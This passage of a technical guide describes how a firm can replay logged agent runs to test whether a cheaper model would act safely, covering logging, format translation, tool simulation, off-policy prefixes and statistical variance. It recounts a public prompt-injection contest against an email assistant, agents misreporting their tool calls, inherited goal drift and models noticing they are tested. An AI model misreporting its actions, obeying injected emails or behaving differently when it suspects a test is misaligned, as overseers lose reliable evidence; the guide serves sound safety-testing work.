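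Three separate recorders check that account. A wrapper around each tool server saves every request and result, a hook in the command line saves every command, and a third program watches for files that the agent creates, changes or deletes. The agent can read these logs but can't alter them. After the run, another program compares them with the agent's own record to find calls the agent left out or made up, and arguments that don't match. It combines the results into a fidelity score between 0 and 1. In Vispute and Kadam's example, an agent reported searching in the Montreal region when its call had gone to Ashburn. The wholesaler's agent could similarly report passing a bank request to a member of staff when it had called the tool that edits the supplier's record.

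The design includes a mock replay, in which a different model works through an old case using the recorded tool outputs. The software then compares the two models' observations and conclusions at each step, and their final diagnoses. Vispute and Kadam plan to try this on 50 incidents with a changed prompt, but they report no results yet.

There are two reasons to be careful about using these records for a safety replay. First, asking the model to write down its intentions changes the prompt. Vispute and Kadam think this often improves the model's responses. If so, it may also alter how safely the model behaves, and the firm would have to keep asking for the notes after switching models. Second, a replay needs the complete requests, which the compact records don't contain. Vispute and Kadam estimate that a ten-step case takes 25 to 130 kilobytes in their format, against about 560 for conventional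 snapshots. To keep the complete requests, the firm would have to turn on the optional raw capture. It would also have to mark the cases it wanted to keep, because by default the software retains only 50 cases and deletes them after 14 days.

A firm that controls its own harness will probably do best to save each request inside the harness and put wrappers around the tools that can do damage. The saved requests provide the input for the replay, and the wrappers record what the original agent actually did. If the harness is closed, a proxy is a reasonable way to save the requests instead.

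### Translating the request

A request saved from one provider rarely works unchanged with another. Some differences are only in format, but others affect what information the candidate model has or how it treats an email.

A harness usually sends a list of messages labelled as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool, but a language model reads a single sequence of tokens. A chat template turns the list into that sequence by adding markers between messages. Each family of models learns its own markers in training. Hosted providers apply the template themselves, but a firm running an open model on its own machines has to make sure its server uses the right one. With the wrong template, a capable model may ramble, fail to call tools, or fail to distinguish instructions from email text.

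Tool-call formats also differ between providers. One requires a call's arguments as a structured object and the result inside the next user message, while another requires the arguments as a string and the result in its own message. The translation has to preserve the identifiers that link each result to its call, especially where the original model made two calls at once, as in the last step of the wholesaler's run. Some open models' templates allow only one call per response or have no place for tool results.

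If a candidate model has no separate format for tool results, the tester can paste them into user messages. This can affect safety because developers train many models to give less authority to text from a tool than to text from the user. An attacker's email that the original model received as a tool result would reach the candidate as a user's request. If the candidate obeyed it, the tester couldn't tell whether the model or the change of format caused this. If the firm would have to use the same workaround after switching models, the test is still a fair one of the system it would deploy, though not of the model alone.

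Hidden reasoning is harder to deal with. Many models write out reasoning before they respond, but providers often return it only as a summary, or in an encrypted form that another company's model can't use, so the tester has to leave it out. The candidate's input then shows that the original model searched for an invoice but not why, and the candidate has to continue the original model's unfinished work. A prefix that contains earlier responses by a different model is called an off-policy prefix. Losing the reasoning makes the prefix less like anything the candidate would have produced.

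The comparison favours the original model if the control replay includes that model's own earlier reasoning. Running the control both with and without that reasoning is a sensible precaution. If the original is less safe without it, the missing reasoning probably also causes some of the candidate's extra failures. The first prefix of each run avoids the problem because it contains no earlier responses, but in the wholesaler's case it ends before the model opens the email.

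Long prefixes may not fit in the candidate model's context window, even if its limit is the same as the original model's. If the candidate splits the same text into 1.25 times as many tokens, a prefix of 170,000 tokens becomes 212,500, which exceeds a limit of 200,000. Cutting the oldest messages might remove the approval that made a payment legitimate or the email that made it suspicious. The tester should either shorten the prefix as the firm's harness would in real use or report it as too long. Dropping these cases without reporting them would bias the test, since the longest runs are often the most complicated.

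Providers may also run filters that block a request before it reaches the model or stop a response afterwards. A log full of attack emails is likely to trigger some of these filters. A blocked request is a safe outcome for a firm that will use the same provider with the same filter, but it shows nothing about the model. A firm planning to run the model itself won't have the filter, so it is best to record blocked requests separately. The provider may instead pass a flagged request to another model, as Anthropic does for some queries, which is easiest to notice by checking the reported model name.

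Hagar ran all six models at "medium" reasoning effort, but two companies' medium settings may not involve the same amount of reasoning. There is no neutral choice, so the wholesaler should test each model with the settings it would pay for in real use.

Before starting a large replay, the tester should convert a few dozen requests to the new model's format and read the results, including the full text that a local server passes to the model. Converting them back to the original format also helps reveal anything that was lost. These checks are tedious, but without them the tester could mistake the effect of a missing tool description for a weakness in the model.

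### Keeping or rewriting the prompt

For six months, whenever the original model did something odd, somebody added a sentence to the wholesaler's prompt to prevent it from happening again. The candidate model may not need those sentences and may need others that nobody has written.

If the tester keeps the wording fixed and translates only the format, the replay estimates what would happen if the firm changed the model and nothing else, as many firms do at first. If an engineer rewrites the prompt for the candidate first, the replay estimates how safe the candidate can be after some work. Both estimates are useful, but a supplier who tunes the prompt for the candidate and not for the original model is likely to make the candidate look better than it would be after a simple swap.

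Hagar gave all six models the same short system prompt, which was fair because it was written for the experiment and not for any one model. A production prompt, by contrast, is written for the model already in use. Running both models with both the old prompt and one rewritten for the candidate separates the effect of the prompt from that of the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original model is unsafe on 4 of 1,000 prefixes with either prompt, while the candidate is unsafe on 13 with the old prompt and 6 with the new one. Switching models but keeping the old prompt would add 9 unsafe responses per thousand. Rewriting the prompt would remove 7 of those, and the remaining 2 could be due to chance.

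If the engineer rewrites the prompt while looking at the test cases, the result will be too optimistic. The engineer should therefore split the log into a tuning set and a test set before starting. The split should be by run, or better still by supplier, because prefixes from the same run share most of their text.

It isn't always obvious whether a change is translation or tuning. Moving a tool result because the new provider requires it is translation, while adding a warning that emails may contain malicious instructions is tuning, even if it is only one line. Single-step replays also limit what a rewritten prompt can test, because the earlier responses in each prefix came from the original model under the old wording. With the new prompt, the candidate might have opened a different file two steps earlier, and only a continued replay would show that.

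### The email challenge

A log of emails can miss much of an agent's input, as Irarrázaval's public contest of February 2026 shows. He gave an AI assistant called Fiu an email address, put a secret in a file named secrets.env, and invited people at hackmyclaw.com to trick Fiu into revealing it. Fiu ran on OpenClaw, a widely used personal assistant, with Claude Opus 4.6. Its security instructions were a few lines that barred it from revealing credentials, changing its own files, running commands or sending data elsewhere because of something in an email. It could send replies but had instructions not to.

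The contest reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, and three days later Fiu had received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports a final total of more than 6,000 emails from over 2,000 people. The secret never leaked, although senders impersonated administrators, invented emergencies and compliance audits, and wrote in several languages. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Google suspended Fiu's account for three days because of the volume of mail, and the model cost more than $500 to run, or roughly 8 cents per email.

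Opus 4.6 received more than the text of the 6,000 emails, so sending only the emails to a few cheaper models and counting the leaks wouldn't reliably show how much the choice of model mattered.

Fiu at first read its emails in batches because it checked the inbox once an hour, according to a description of the contest quoted on Hacker News. When the first few messages in a batch were obvious attacks, it became more suspicious of the rest. A clever email that might have worked alone could follow five clumsy ones asking for the same file. Irarrázaval concluded that this had contaminated the experiment and changed the setup so Fiu read each email in a fresh context. His account doesn't give the number of emails handled each way.

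Fiu also recognised that it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. At around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise", and some people had written to congratulate it on its fame. One Hacker News commenter noticed that Fiu had begun labelling almost all mail as an attack, including messages it would probably have treated as friendly greetings earlier.

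A fresh context might not have removed that suspicion. IronCore Labs, a security company, found that OpenClaw loads the current and previous day's memory files when a user starts a new session. It also found that text the agent had flagged as suspicious could end up in those files without a warning. If Fiu's new sessions loaded its notes in the same way, each email still reached an agent that expected an attack.

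The number of attempts may also be misleading. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval reported that after a few hundred attacks Fiu started skipping emails that looked like earlier ones, and that he had to restart it several times. An agent that barely reads an email is hard to trick with it, but would also be a poor assistant. Some of the 6,000 attempts were therefore weaker tests than others. Separately, Willison (2026) points out that a more sophisticated attacker might still have got through.

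To replay each email with a fresh agent, the tester would start from Fiu's published configuration, with an empty memory and a fake secret. They would disconnect the agent's outgoing mail, deliver one email, let the agent work, save the result, then delete everything else and start again with the next email. OpenClaw was built on Pi, the harness that TRACE uses, so much of the necessary logging already exists.

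This would be a harder test than the original contest because no neighbouring message would reveal the attack and no note would tell the agent to expect one. Even Opus 4.6 might leak the secret under these conditions, so the tester would have to run it again instead of reusing its score of zero from the contest. Some evaluation awareness would remain because many of the emails name secrets.env and some mention the contest.

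Replaying the original batches in order, with the memory files as they stood at each point, would instead test whether a weaker model would have survived the contest as it happened. But the memory files contain Opus 4.6's conclusion that it was under attack, so the replay would give the weaker model a conclusion it might never have reached by itself. The tester could let each candidate build up its own memory, but the models' inputs would then become increasingly different.

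A business choosing a model would learn more from a third version, with one attack hidden among a normal day's invoices, complaints and newsletters. This version would also test whether the agent stayed useful, which the contest barely did. None of these versions would include an attacker who adapts to the agent's answers. Irarrázaval considered a 20-message exchange more dangerous than 20 separate attempts, but he couldn't afford to have Fiu reply to everyone.

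He wished he had tested weaker models but gave no date for doing so, and as of early December 2026 he doesn't appear to have published such a test. The contest is good evidence that a strong model on high alert can resist thousands of amateur attacks, but it doesn't show how much of that resistance was due to the alert rather than the model.

### The replay loop

The code below outlines a single-step replay with a fixed prompt. The list of models includes the original as a control. Shuffling the jobs keeps a change at a provider from affecting only one part of the test. Responses that are too long, filtered or unreadable get their own labels so that none counts as safe by default.

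```text
prefixes = random_sample(log, n)
models   = [original, candidate]
jobs     = shuffle(all combinations of prefix, model, repeat)

for prefix, model, repeat in jobs:

    request = translate(prefix, model)     # new format, same wording

    if count_tokens(request, model) > model.context_limit:
        save(prefix, model, repeat, outcome = "too long")
        continue

    response = send(request, model)
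    save(prefix, model, repeat, request, response,
         response.reported_model, current_time)

    if response.blocked_by_filter:
        outcome = "filtered"
    else if not can_parse(response):
        outcome = "unreadable"
    else:
        # the grader does not see the model's name
        outcome = grade(prefix, parse(response))

    save(prefix, model, repeat, outcome)
    # never run the tool calls in the response
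```

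## What to do when the new model takes a different action

A log records the results of the original model's tool calls. If the new model makes a call that the original didn't, the tester has no recorded result to return and must either stop the run or get a result from somewhere else.

### One different call

In the wholesaler's logged run, the model searched for the invoice after opening the supplier's message. Suppose the candidate instead looks up the supplier's record, which isn't in the log. If the replay software returns the next recorded result, the candidate will receive an invoice in response to a query about a bank account.

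Once the candidate model takes a different action, the rest of the log no longer matches its run. The third logged prefix includes an invoice search that the candidate never made and leaves out the record it tried to view. If the candidate then changes the account number, the log doesn't contain the results, such as a confirmation from the database, a reply from the supplier or a later payment to the wrong account.

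Runs can diverge quickly after one action changes. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, carry out tasks on live websites by choosing from a list of the actions available on each page. They then deleted the action it had chosen first and ran the task again. One step later, the model chose the same action in both runs 28.1% of the time, followed by 22.2% and 27.3% at the next two steps. After that first step, the word overlap between the pages reached in the two runs was 0.52, where 1 means the same words. Aghzal and colleagues considered the runs incomparable after a single step. A rerun with nothing deleted would show how much of the divergence came from chance or from changes to the websites.

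Changing one action can also change the outcome of a long run. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) took 62 failed agent runs, averaging 66 steps, and asked 13 models to suggest one replacement action for each run. The best model's suggestions raised the success rate by 51 percentage points compared with repeating the original action.

### Stopping after one response

The simplest remedy is a single-step replay. It stops after the candidate's first response, so the tester doesn't have to supply a result for the candidate's call. The tester can do this at every prefix in the log to detect any response that is unsafe in itself, such as a call that changes the bank account or sends the invoice to a stranger.

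Grading only the new model's next action can't detect harm that takes several steps. A careful agent might look up the supplier's record before passing the request to a person, and a careless one might look it up before changing the account. The grader is given only the lookup, which is the same in both cases. This limitation may not matter much in ordinary chat, because Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. It probably matters more for an agent that makes dozens of tool calls without human input.

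An unsafe rate per response can also hide a higher risk per run if the candidate takes more steps than the original. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) reports coding tests in which Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 79 steps and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 35 on the same tasks. If each response from either model had an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, about 3.4% of Opus's runs and 7.6% of Haiku's would contain an unsafe response. Smaller models don't always take more steps (GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 13 and the larger Sol 18), so the tester has to let the candidate keep running to find out how many it takes.

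### Returning recorded results

The candidate can continue for a while if the replay software returns the recorded result whenever a call matches one in the log. When a call has no match, the tester can make the run fail, supply a preset answer, return an error, or search a wider set of recorded runs, according to ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it*, a guide to a tool for replaying agent runs. The guide also recommends replaying the run unchanged before swapping the model. If that replay takes a very different path, the run depends on something missing from the recording, and the tester can't trust a comparison based on that run.

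This method can detect unsafe behaviour over several steps, provided the candidate stays close to the original's path. Some unmatched calls can also show unsafe behaviour. For example, if the call would change a supplier's bank account without approval, the grader can mark it unsafe without knowing how the database would have responded. The tester should therefore grade each unmatched call before ending the run.

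Dropping the runs with misses would make most candidates look safer than they are, because the remaining runs are those in which the candidate acted like the original model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the candidate stays within the log in 700 of 1,000 runs and does something unsafe in 2 of those 700. In the other 300, it makes a call that has no match in the log, and 12 of those calls are unsafe. The unsafe rate is 0.3% among the completed runs but at least 1.4% among all runs, since 288 runs remain unresolved.

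Returning an error after every miss keeps the runs going but may bias the result the other way. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour, so a candidate that keeps getting artificial errors may look worse than it is. Recorded results can also contradict what the candidate has done. If it changes an account number and then reads the record to check, the log returns the old number, and the candidate might reasonably make the change again.

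Vispute and Kadam's mock replay is a good way to compare the conclusions two models draw from the same evidence, but it doesn't test what evidence the new model would have looked for.

### Simulating the tools

A language model can also write the missing tool results. Given the candidate's call, it writes what the tool would probably have returned, so the candidate can follow any path. Williams and colleagues tested this on OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex runs can involve hundreds of calls that read or change files and outside services. They uniformly sampled about 120,000 trajectories from the traffic for which they had the full state of the code.

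They gave the simulator four aids:

- The original trajectory, so that an identical call could get an identical result and a similar call a plausible variation. This also helped reproduce failures in the original run, such as a service that was briefly unavailable. It helps less once the candidate takes a very different path.
- The code as it stood at the time, in a container (an isolated environment for running software). If a command needed nothing from outside, the simulator could run it and return the real output.
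- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, which showed what each tool's answers usually looked like.
- Read-only access to network services, to work out what a network call would have returned.

To measure realism, they used a discriminator based on GPT-5.4. It read a shared prefix and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, in random order, and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had no aids and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four, where 50% would be chance. Each aid they tested appeared to help on its own, and the gains appeared to add up. They had also spent eight rounds improving the simulator's and the discriminator's prompts in turn, so the discriminator wasn't deliberately weak.

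A simulator's answer can be realistic but wrong. Suppose the wholesaler's candidate checks whether the new account number is already on file. A simulator without the supplier database could plausibly answer yes or no, and the candidate's next action would depend on that guess. The discriminator was also built on the same model as the simulator, so it may have missed errors that another model or a person would notice. Another OpenAI result is more reassuring for safety testing, because when GPT-5.4 continued from its own logged prefixes with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in real internal traffic.

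These results may not carry over to a cheaper candidate. The log came from GPT-5.4 and the new runs came from GPT-5.5, a newer large model. The two probably use tools in similar ways, but a weak model may make odder calls. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a small model that wrote the same failing call six times on the study's worst task. When the harness banned exact repeats, the model added pieces of the error message to the call. A real tool would reject such a call, but a language model simulating the tool might work out what the candidate meant and return a useful answer. The candidate would then look more capable than it is, and might go on to do harm that it could not have done with the real tool.

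A firm can check whether the simulator matches the real tool by sending a sample of the candidate model's most unusual calls to a copy of that tool and comparing the results.

### Restoring the environment

If the firm controls a tool, it can run a copy of the tool instead of guessing what the tool would return. The candidate model's calls then take effect in the copy, and the tester can inspect the supplier's record there at the end.

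Canale and Soulis use an unusually strict method to restore an environment's state. Their agents work in OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online retailer, with customers, orders, refunds, stock and outgoing mail. OpsWorld keeps all its state in one data structure, and each tool always gives the same result for the same state and arguments. To return to the moment before step t, the software reruns the recorded actions a₁ … aₜ₋₁ from the initial state. It checks that every result matches the recording byte for byte, and only then inserts the new action and lets the agent continue. It also stores a hash of each task's initial state and will not run the task if the program that generates it has changed.

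Without such a check, the tester could mistake a restoration error for a difference between models. For example, if the restored database was missing the note that a payment had been approved, the candidate model might refuse a payment that the original model had correctly made.

*ReplayRCA* has the same agent continue after the changed action to find out which mistakes caused a failure. To compare models, the tester would instead have the candidate model take over at step t or restart the run from the initial state.

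An ordinary business system won't produce byte-for-byte identical output when rerun, because it adds new timestamps and identifiers each time. The wholesaler could restore its supplier database from a backup, set the clock to the original date and ignore those fields in the comparison. But it couldn't restore websites it doesn't control or reproduce people's reactions.

Most firms will probably need to combine copies of their own databases, recorded results for outside services, and a simulator for the rest. The replay software should record which of these each answer came from. If most of the new model's unsafe actions followed simulated answers, the tester should examine those answers before attributing the actions to the model.

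### Keeping live systems disconnected

Williams and colleagues decided against connecting the candidate to the real mailbox and database because an unreleased model could leak sensitive information or make damaging changes during the test meant to predict such actions. Live systems would provide accurate answers, but they contain today's data rather than the data from the logged run, so the replay would be poor. Running the same prefix fifty times could also send the supplier fifty emails.

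A replay can trigger real actions by accident. At the time of writing, ZenML's tool passes calls through to live tools by default, and its guide warns that a replayed refund call "refunds the card again". The guide also warns that after a network failure, the server may have created the replay even though the user never received a reply, so retrying could run it twice.

The test machine should have no working passwords for live systems and no route to the outside network, which is safer than relying on a setting in the replay software. Even read-only access can be risky if the candidate model can choose which web address to open, because an attacker's email could cause it to put confidential text in the address.

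### Prefixes written by a stronger model

Even with perfect tool results, a replay that starts in the middle of a run gives the candidate an off-policy prefix, in which the original model made the earlier decisions. A single-step replay therefore estimates the candidate's unsafe rate over the mix of prefixes that the original model's runs produce. If the firm switches models completely, it needs the rate over the mix that the candidate's own runs would produce.

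A weak candidate will often find D_O easier. By the third prefix of the wholesaler's run, the original has opened the right message and found the right invoice, so the candidate doesn't have to recover from a wrong turn. The prefix also contains examples of how to do the job. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a test that uses this effect by giving models with no assistant training the first few steps of a trained model's run, to help them start working as agents.

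In real use, a weak model's context would instead contain its own earlier mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that errors in a model's context lead it to make more errors, an effect called self-conditioning, and that hiding older turns reduces this effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the effect doesn't depend on a model's size and disappears when the model reasons before answering. A candidate that answers without reasoning may therefore benefit most from an error-free prefix.

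The experiment closest to a single-step replay is by Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They had one model write the first part of a conversation and another write only the last response, for every ordered pair of nine models. For each conversation e, they compared model B's score after A's turns with its score after its own:

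Δ(A→B) = average over e of [s(A→B, e) − s(B→B, e)].

One of their tests had three turns, each adding requirements such as a format or a length, and a model passed if its last response met them all. GPT-5-nano's pass rate rose by 13 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier turns, and by at least 6 points after each of the other seven models. By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate rose by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points after Sonnet 4.5's turns and fell by almost 8 after GPT-5-nano's. A firm that replayed Sonnet 4.5's log through both small models would therefore overrate GPT-5-nano much more than Haiku, and might choose the wrong one. Correcting for this with figures from another task would be unreliable, because a model's sensitivity to other models' turns on one test was only weakly related to its sensitivity on the other.

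Longer handovers have also helped weaker models. Ganz and colleagues had models fix real software bugs. On the tasks where a switch took place, Haiku 4.5 solved 54.6% working alone and 65.6% when it took over partway from Opus 4.7, which solved 75.8% alone. Haiku solved 60.9% when it got Opus's edited files without the record of how Opus had made them, so it seems to have benefited from both the finished work and reading the earlier steps. In the reverse switch, Opus solved 69.2% after taking over from Haiku, against 79.2% alone on the same tasks. Replaying a cheap model's log could therefore underrate a more expensive candidate.

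Part of the benefit may come from copying the stronger model's habits. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, studied agents that complete a series of related tasks and keep the record of earlier ones. On online shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-4B's success rate was about 35 points higher with the larger Qwen3.5-27B's record than with its own. The smaller model also mentioned verification more often after inheriting the larger one's record, while the larger model mentioned it less often after inheriting the smaller one's. Across all tasks and model pairs, recipients still tended to do better with a stronger model's record when the researchers compared only runs with the same pattern of earlier successes and failures.

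Removing the larger model's written reasoning from the record cut Qwen3.5-4B's average success rate over three kinds of task from 28.6% to 12.5%. Hosted models' logs usually lack that reasoning, so replaying them may overstate the candidate's performance less. If the firm has the original model's reasoning, it should at least leave out the reasoning for the step under test. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that paired the prompt for one decision with part of the reasoning for another. The model gave a probability of about 60–67% to the action that matched the reasoning and 13–17% to the one that matched the prompt.

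All these experiments measured capability. The nearest evidence on safety comes from the opposite case, in which stronger models continue a weak model's run. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used a stock-trading simulation in which agents had instructions to maximise profit while other messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. The newer models kept to their instructions over 30 steps when they worked alone. When they took over from a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from the goal, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all versions of the simulation.

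If bad conduct in a prefix can make a model behave badly when it behaves well alone, good conduct may well make a model behave better. It's reasonable to guess that six months of careful decisions by the wholesaler's original model would make a careless candidate look more careful, but none of these experiments measured that.

Menon and colleagues also found that a long history can outweigh a new system prompt. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they changed the system prompt to tell it to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal. A tester who puts a rewritten safety prompt above an old prefix may conclude that the prompt doesn't work, when it would have worked from the start of a run.

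An off-policy prefix can also reveal to the candidate that it is being tested. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some models can tell, when asked, that another model wrote their earlier turns. Models asked only to continue a conversation almost never mentioned this, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so unprompted. But a model may act on what it notices without mentioning it. Some clues came from the test software. One tool had added tags to GPT-5.2's messages that were visible only in the raw requests, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason for thinking that the messages weren't its own. Reading a sample of the raw requests after translating them, which the tester should do anyway, would expose such tags.

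The effect of the prefix isn't an error if the firm plans to switch models in the middle of a run, for example by letting the large model plan and the small one finish, because the candidate will then receive prefixes that another model wrote. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old prefixes through the new model to test such switches.

OpenAI's forecasts are mildly encouraging for a complete switch, because using the previous model's prefixes changed the estimated failure rates by a factor of no more than about 2.5. But both models were large and came from the same series. A firm moving to a much smaller model should measure the effect itself. It can run the candidate from the first message in a restored environment, on perhaps a few hundred cases, and grade its responses to the prefixes it produces. If the candidate is unsafe in 1.3% of responses to the original model's prefixes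 and 2.5% of responses to its own, the single-step replay has missed almost half of the risk.

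## Separating model differences from random variation

A model often gives different responses when run repeatedly on the same prefix, so two equally safe models would still get somewhat different results in a replay. The tester has to work out how much of the difference is due to chance.

### Why one model gives different responses

Most of the variation usually comes from sampling. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks a token at random, favouring likely ones more strongly at lower temperatures. If the wholesaler's agent has a 10% probability of starting a call to the tool that edits supplier records, it will do so in about one response in ten.

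A model can give different responses to the same input even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which Qwen3-235B answered one question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

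The cause was rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the server's kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic) add numbers. The agent's response to a supplier can therefore depend on how busy the provider is. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* notes that splitting a model over a different number of chips can also change its output.

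These rounding differences are tiny and matter mainly when more than one token is reasonably likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1. But once one token differs, everything after it can differ too.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks. A rounding difference can change the router's choice when two experts are nearly tied. Some servers also limit how many tokens each expert takes from a batch, so other users' requests can push a token to a different expert. Routing can still be repeatable. Qwen3-235B, a mixture of experts, gave 1,000 identical answers after Thinking Machines Lab replaced the kernels.

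Other variation comes from outside the model. A provider may update a model without changing its name. Tool results can also change in a continued replay. Runlayer, whose software replays agents' past runs, warns that it simulates new tool results for each replay, so two models may see slightly different data. A language model grading the responses may also give the same response different marks on different days.

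### What temperature zero and fixed seeds can't do

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and reusing it repeats the same random picks. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this makes sampling repeatable but not the arithmetic, which needs batch-invariant kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short responses from the small Qwen3-8B with these kernels, compared with 26 seconds without them. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, has since adopted the approach, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an alternative called LLM-42, which generates text at normal speed, checks it, and goes back where the check fails. Its overhead is roughly proportional to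 the share of traffic that needs to be reproducible.

All this is useful for debugging, but it doesn't show how often a deployed model fails. The wholesaler's agent will run at its normal temperature on a busy server, and setting the temperature to zero can noticeably change its behaviour. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 tasks. In the same harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero, while Devstral-2 did about equally well at 0.2 and zero. Across all settings, including temperature zero, an agent's score on the 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points over ten runs with the same setup.

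Temperature zero can also hide rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them at temperature zero. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. Neither figure gives the average probability of an unsafe response, which the firm needs because an agent normally handles each email once.

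A fixed seed at the normal temperature gives a fair draw for each prefix, but repeating the run gives the same draw. Sharing a seed between two models doesn't make the comparison fairer either, since the same random number picks different words from different models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls fixed seeds and low temperatures brittle for this reason, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance. It is better to keep the live settings and average over many responses.

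### Control replays and the placebo

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) shows how much variation to expect in safety tests. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds. The label (refused, partly complied or complied) changed between seeds for 5–12% of prompts at temperature zero and for 13–24% at temperature 1. The grader caused some of these changes, including at least 9 of the 81 for one model at temperature zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the unstable cases were mostly borderline. Its answers were unstable for 89% of copyright requests but stable for all 15 self-harm requests.

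A control replay measures this variation for the firm's own prefixes. Runlayer's software replays each logged run twice, once with the original model and prompt and once with the proposed change, and compares the two replays with each other rather than with the log. It can also replay a run unchanged to check whether the model or the software has drifted. The software accepts at most 20 runs at a time, which is enough to notice a model that makes frequent mistakes but far too few to measure rare unsafe behaviour.

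The log is an especially misleading control if the tester chose cases by their outcomes. Canale and Soulis selected 62 failed runs on tasks the agent had failed repeatedly. When they restored each run at a random step and replayed the agent's own action there, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Conversely, if the wholesaler replays only messages that the original model handled safely, some of those successes were luck, and the original would fail on a few of them if it ran again. Comparing the candidate with the log would therefore count all of the candidate's chance failures and none of the original's.

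Canale and Soulis remove this effect with a placebo. To score a replacement action a′ at step t, they let the agent continue k = 5 times after a′ and another 5 times after its own action aₜ, using the same software both times. With Y = 1 for a successful continuation, the score is

(1/k) × [Y₁(t, a′) + … + Y_k(t, a′)] − (1/k) × [Y₁(t, aₜ) + … + Y_k(t, aₜ)].

In one example, Gemini 3.8 Flash proposed a different refund and all five continuations failed, while three of the five placebo continuations succeeded. The score was therefore −60 points, and the advice probably did harm. Without the placebo comparison, the advice would have seemed to make no difference to a run that had failed anyway.

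The control for a model comparison is the original model, restarted at the same step as the candidate with the same restored database, simulated tools and grader. If the original model behaves worse than it did in the log, the test setup may also be causing some of the candidate's failures.

The tester should run the two models' jobs in random order over the same days, and request a dated version of a hosted model if the provider offers one. Canale and Soulis note that only open-weight models can really be pinned, and for those the tester should also record the server software and its settings.

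A good check on the whole procedure is to run the control twice and analyse the two sets of results as if they came from different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this a null test. A large difference between the two sets would point to a fault in the procedure.

### How precise the comparison is

Let oᵢ and cᵢ be the probabilities that the original and the candidate respond unsafely to prefix i, and let dᵢ = cᵢ − oᵢ. The tester draws n prefixes, gets K responses to each from both models, and averages the differences in their unsafe shares. If the prefixes and responses are independent, the variance of that average is

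(1/n) × { Var(dᵢ) + (1/K) × mean of [oᵢ(1 − oᵢ) + cᵢ(1 − cᵢ)] }.

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Wang calls the first term data noise because it comes from which prefixes were sampled, and the second prediction noise because it comes from variation in the models' responses. Sampling more responses per prefix reduces only the prediction noise.

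Suppose 2% of the wholesaler's prefixes are risky, and the candidate is unsafe on 65% of its attempts at those and the original on 20%. If neither is ever unsafe on the rest, their overall unsafe rates are 1.3% and 0.4%, as in the earlier table of 2,000 prefixes. With one response per prefix from each model, the standard error of the difference between these rates is 0.24 percentage points. Ten responses per prefix reduce it to 0.15, and further repeats can't bring it below 0.14. Using the same 20,000 responses per model on 20,000 different prefixes would reduce it to 0.08, so new prefixes reduce the error more than repeats do, as long as the log has enough of them.

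It makes sense to sample the cheap model repeatedly. If the original model costs 80 times as much, getting ten responses from the cheap model instead of one for each response from the original raises the total cost by 11% but reduces the variance by 35%.

### Testing the 2,000 prefixes

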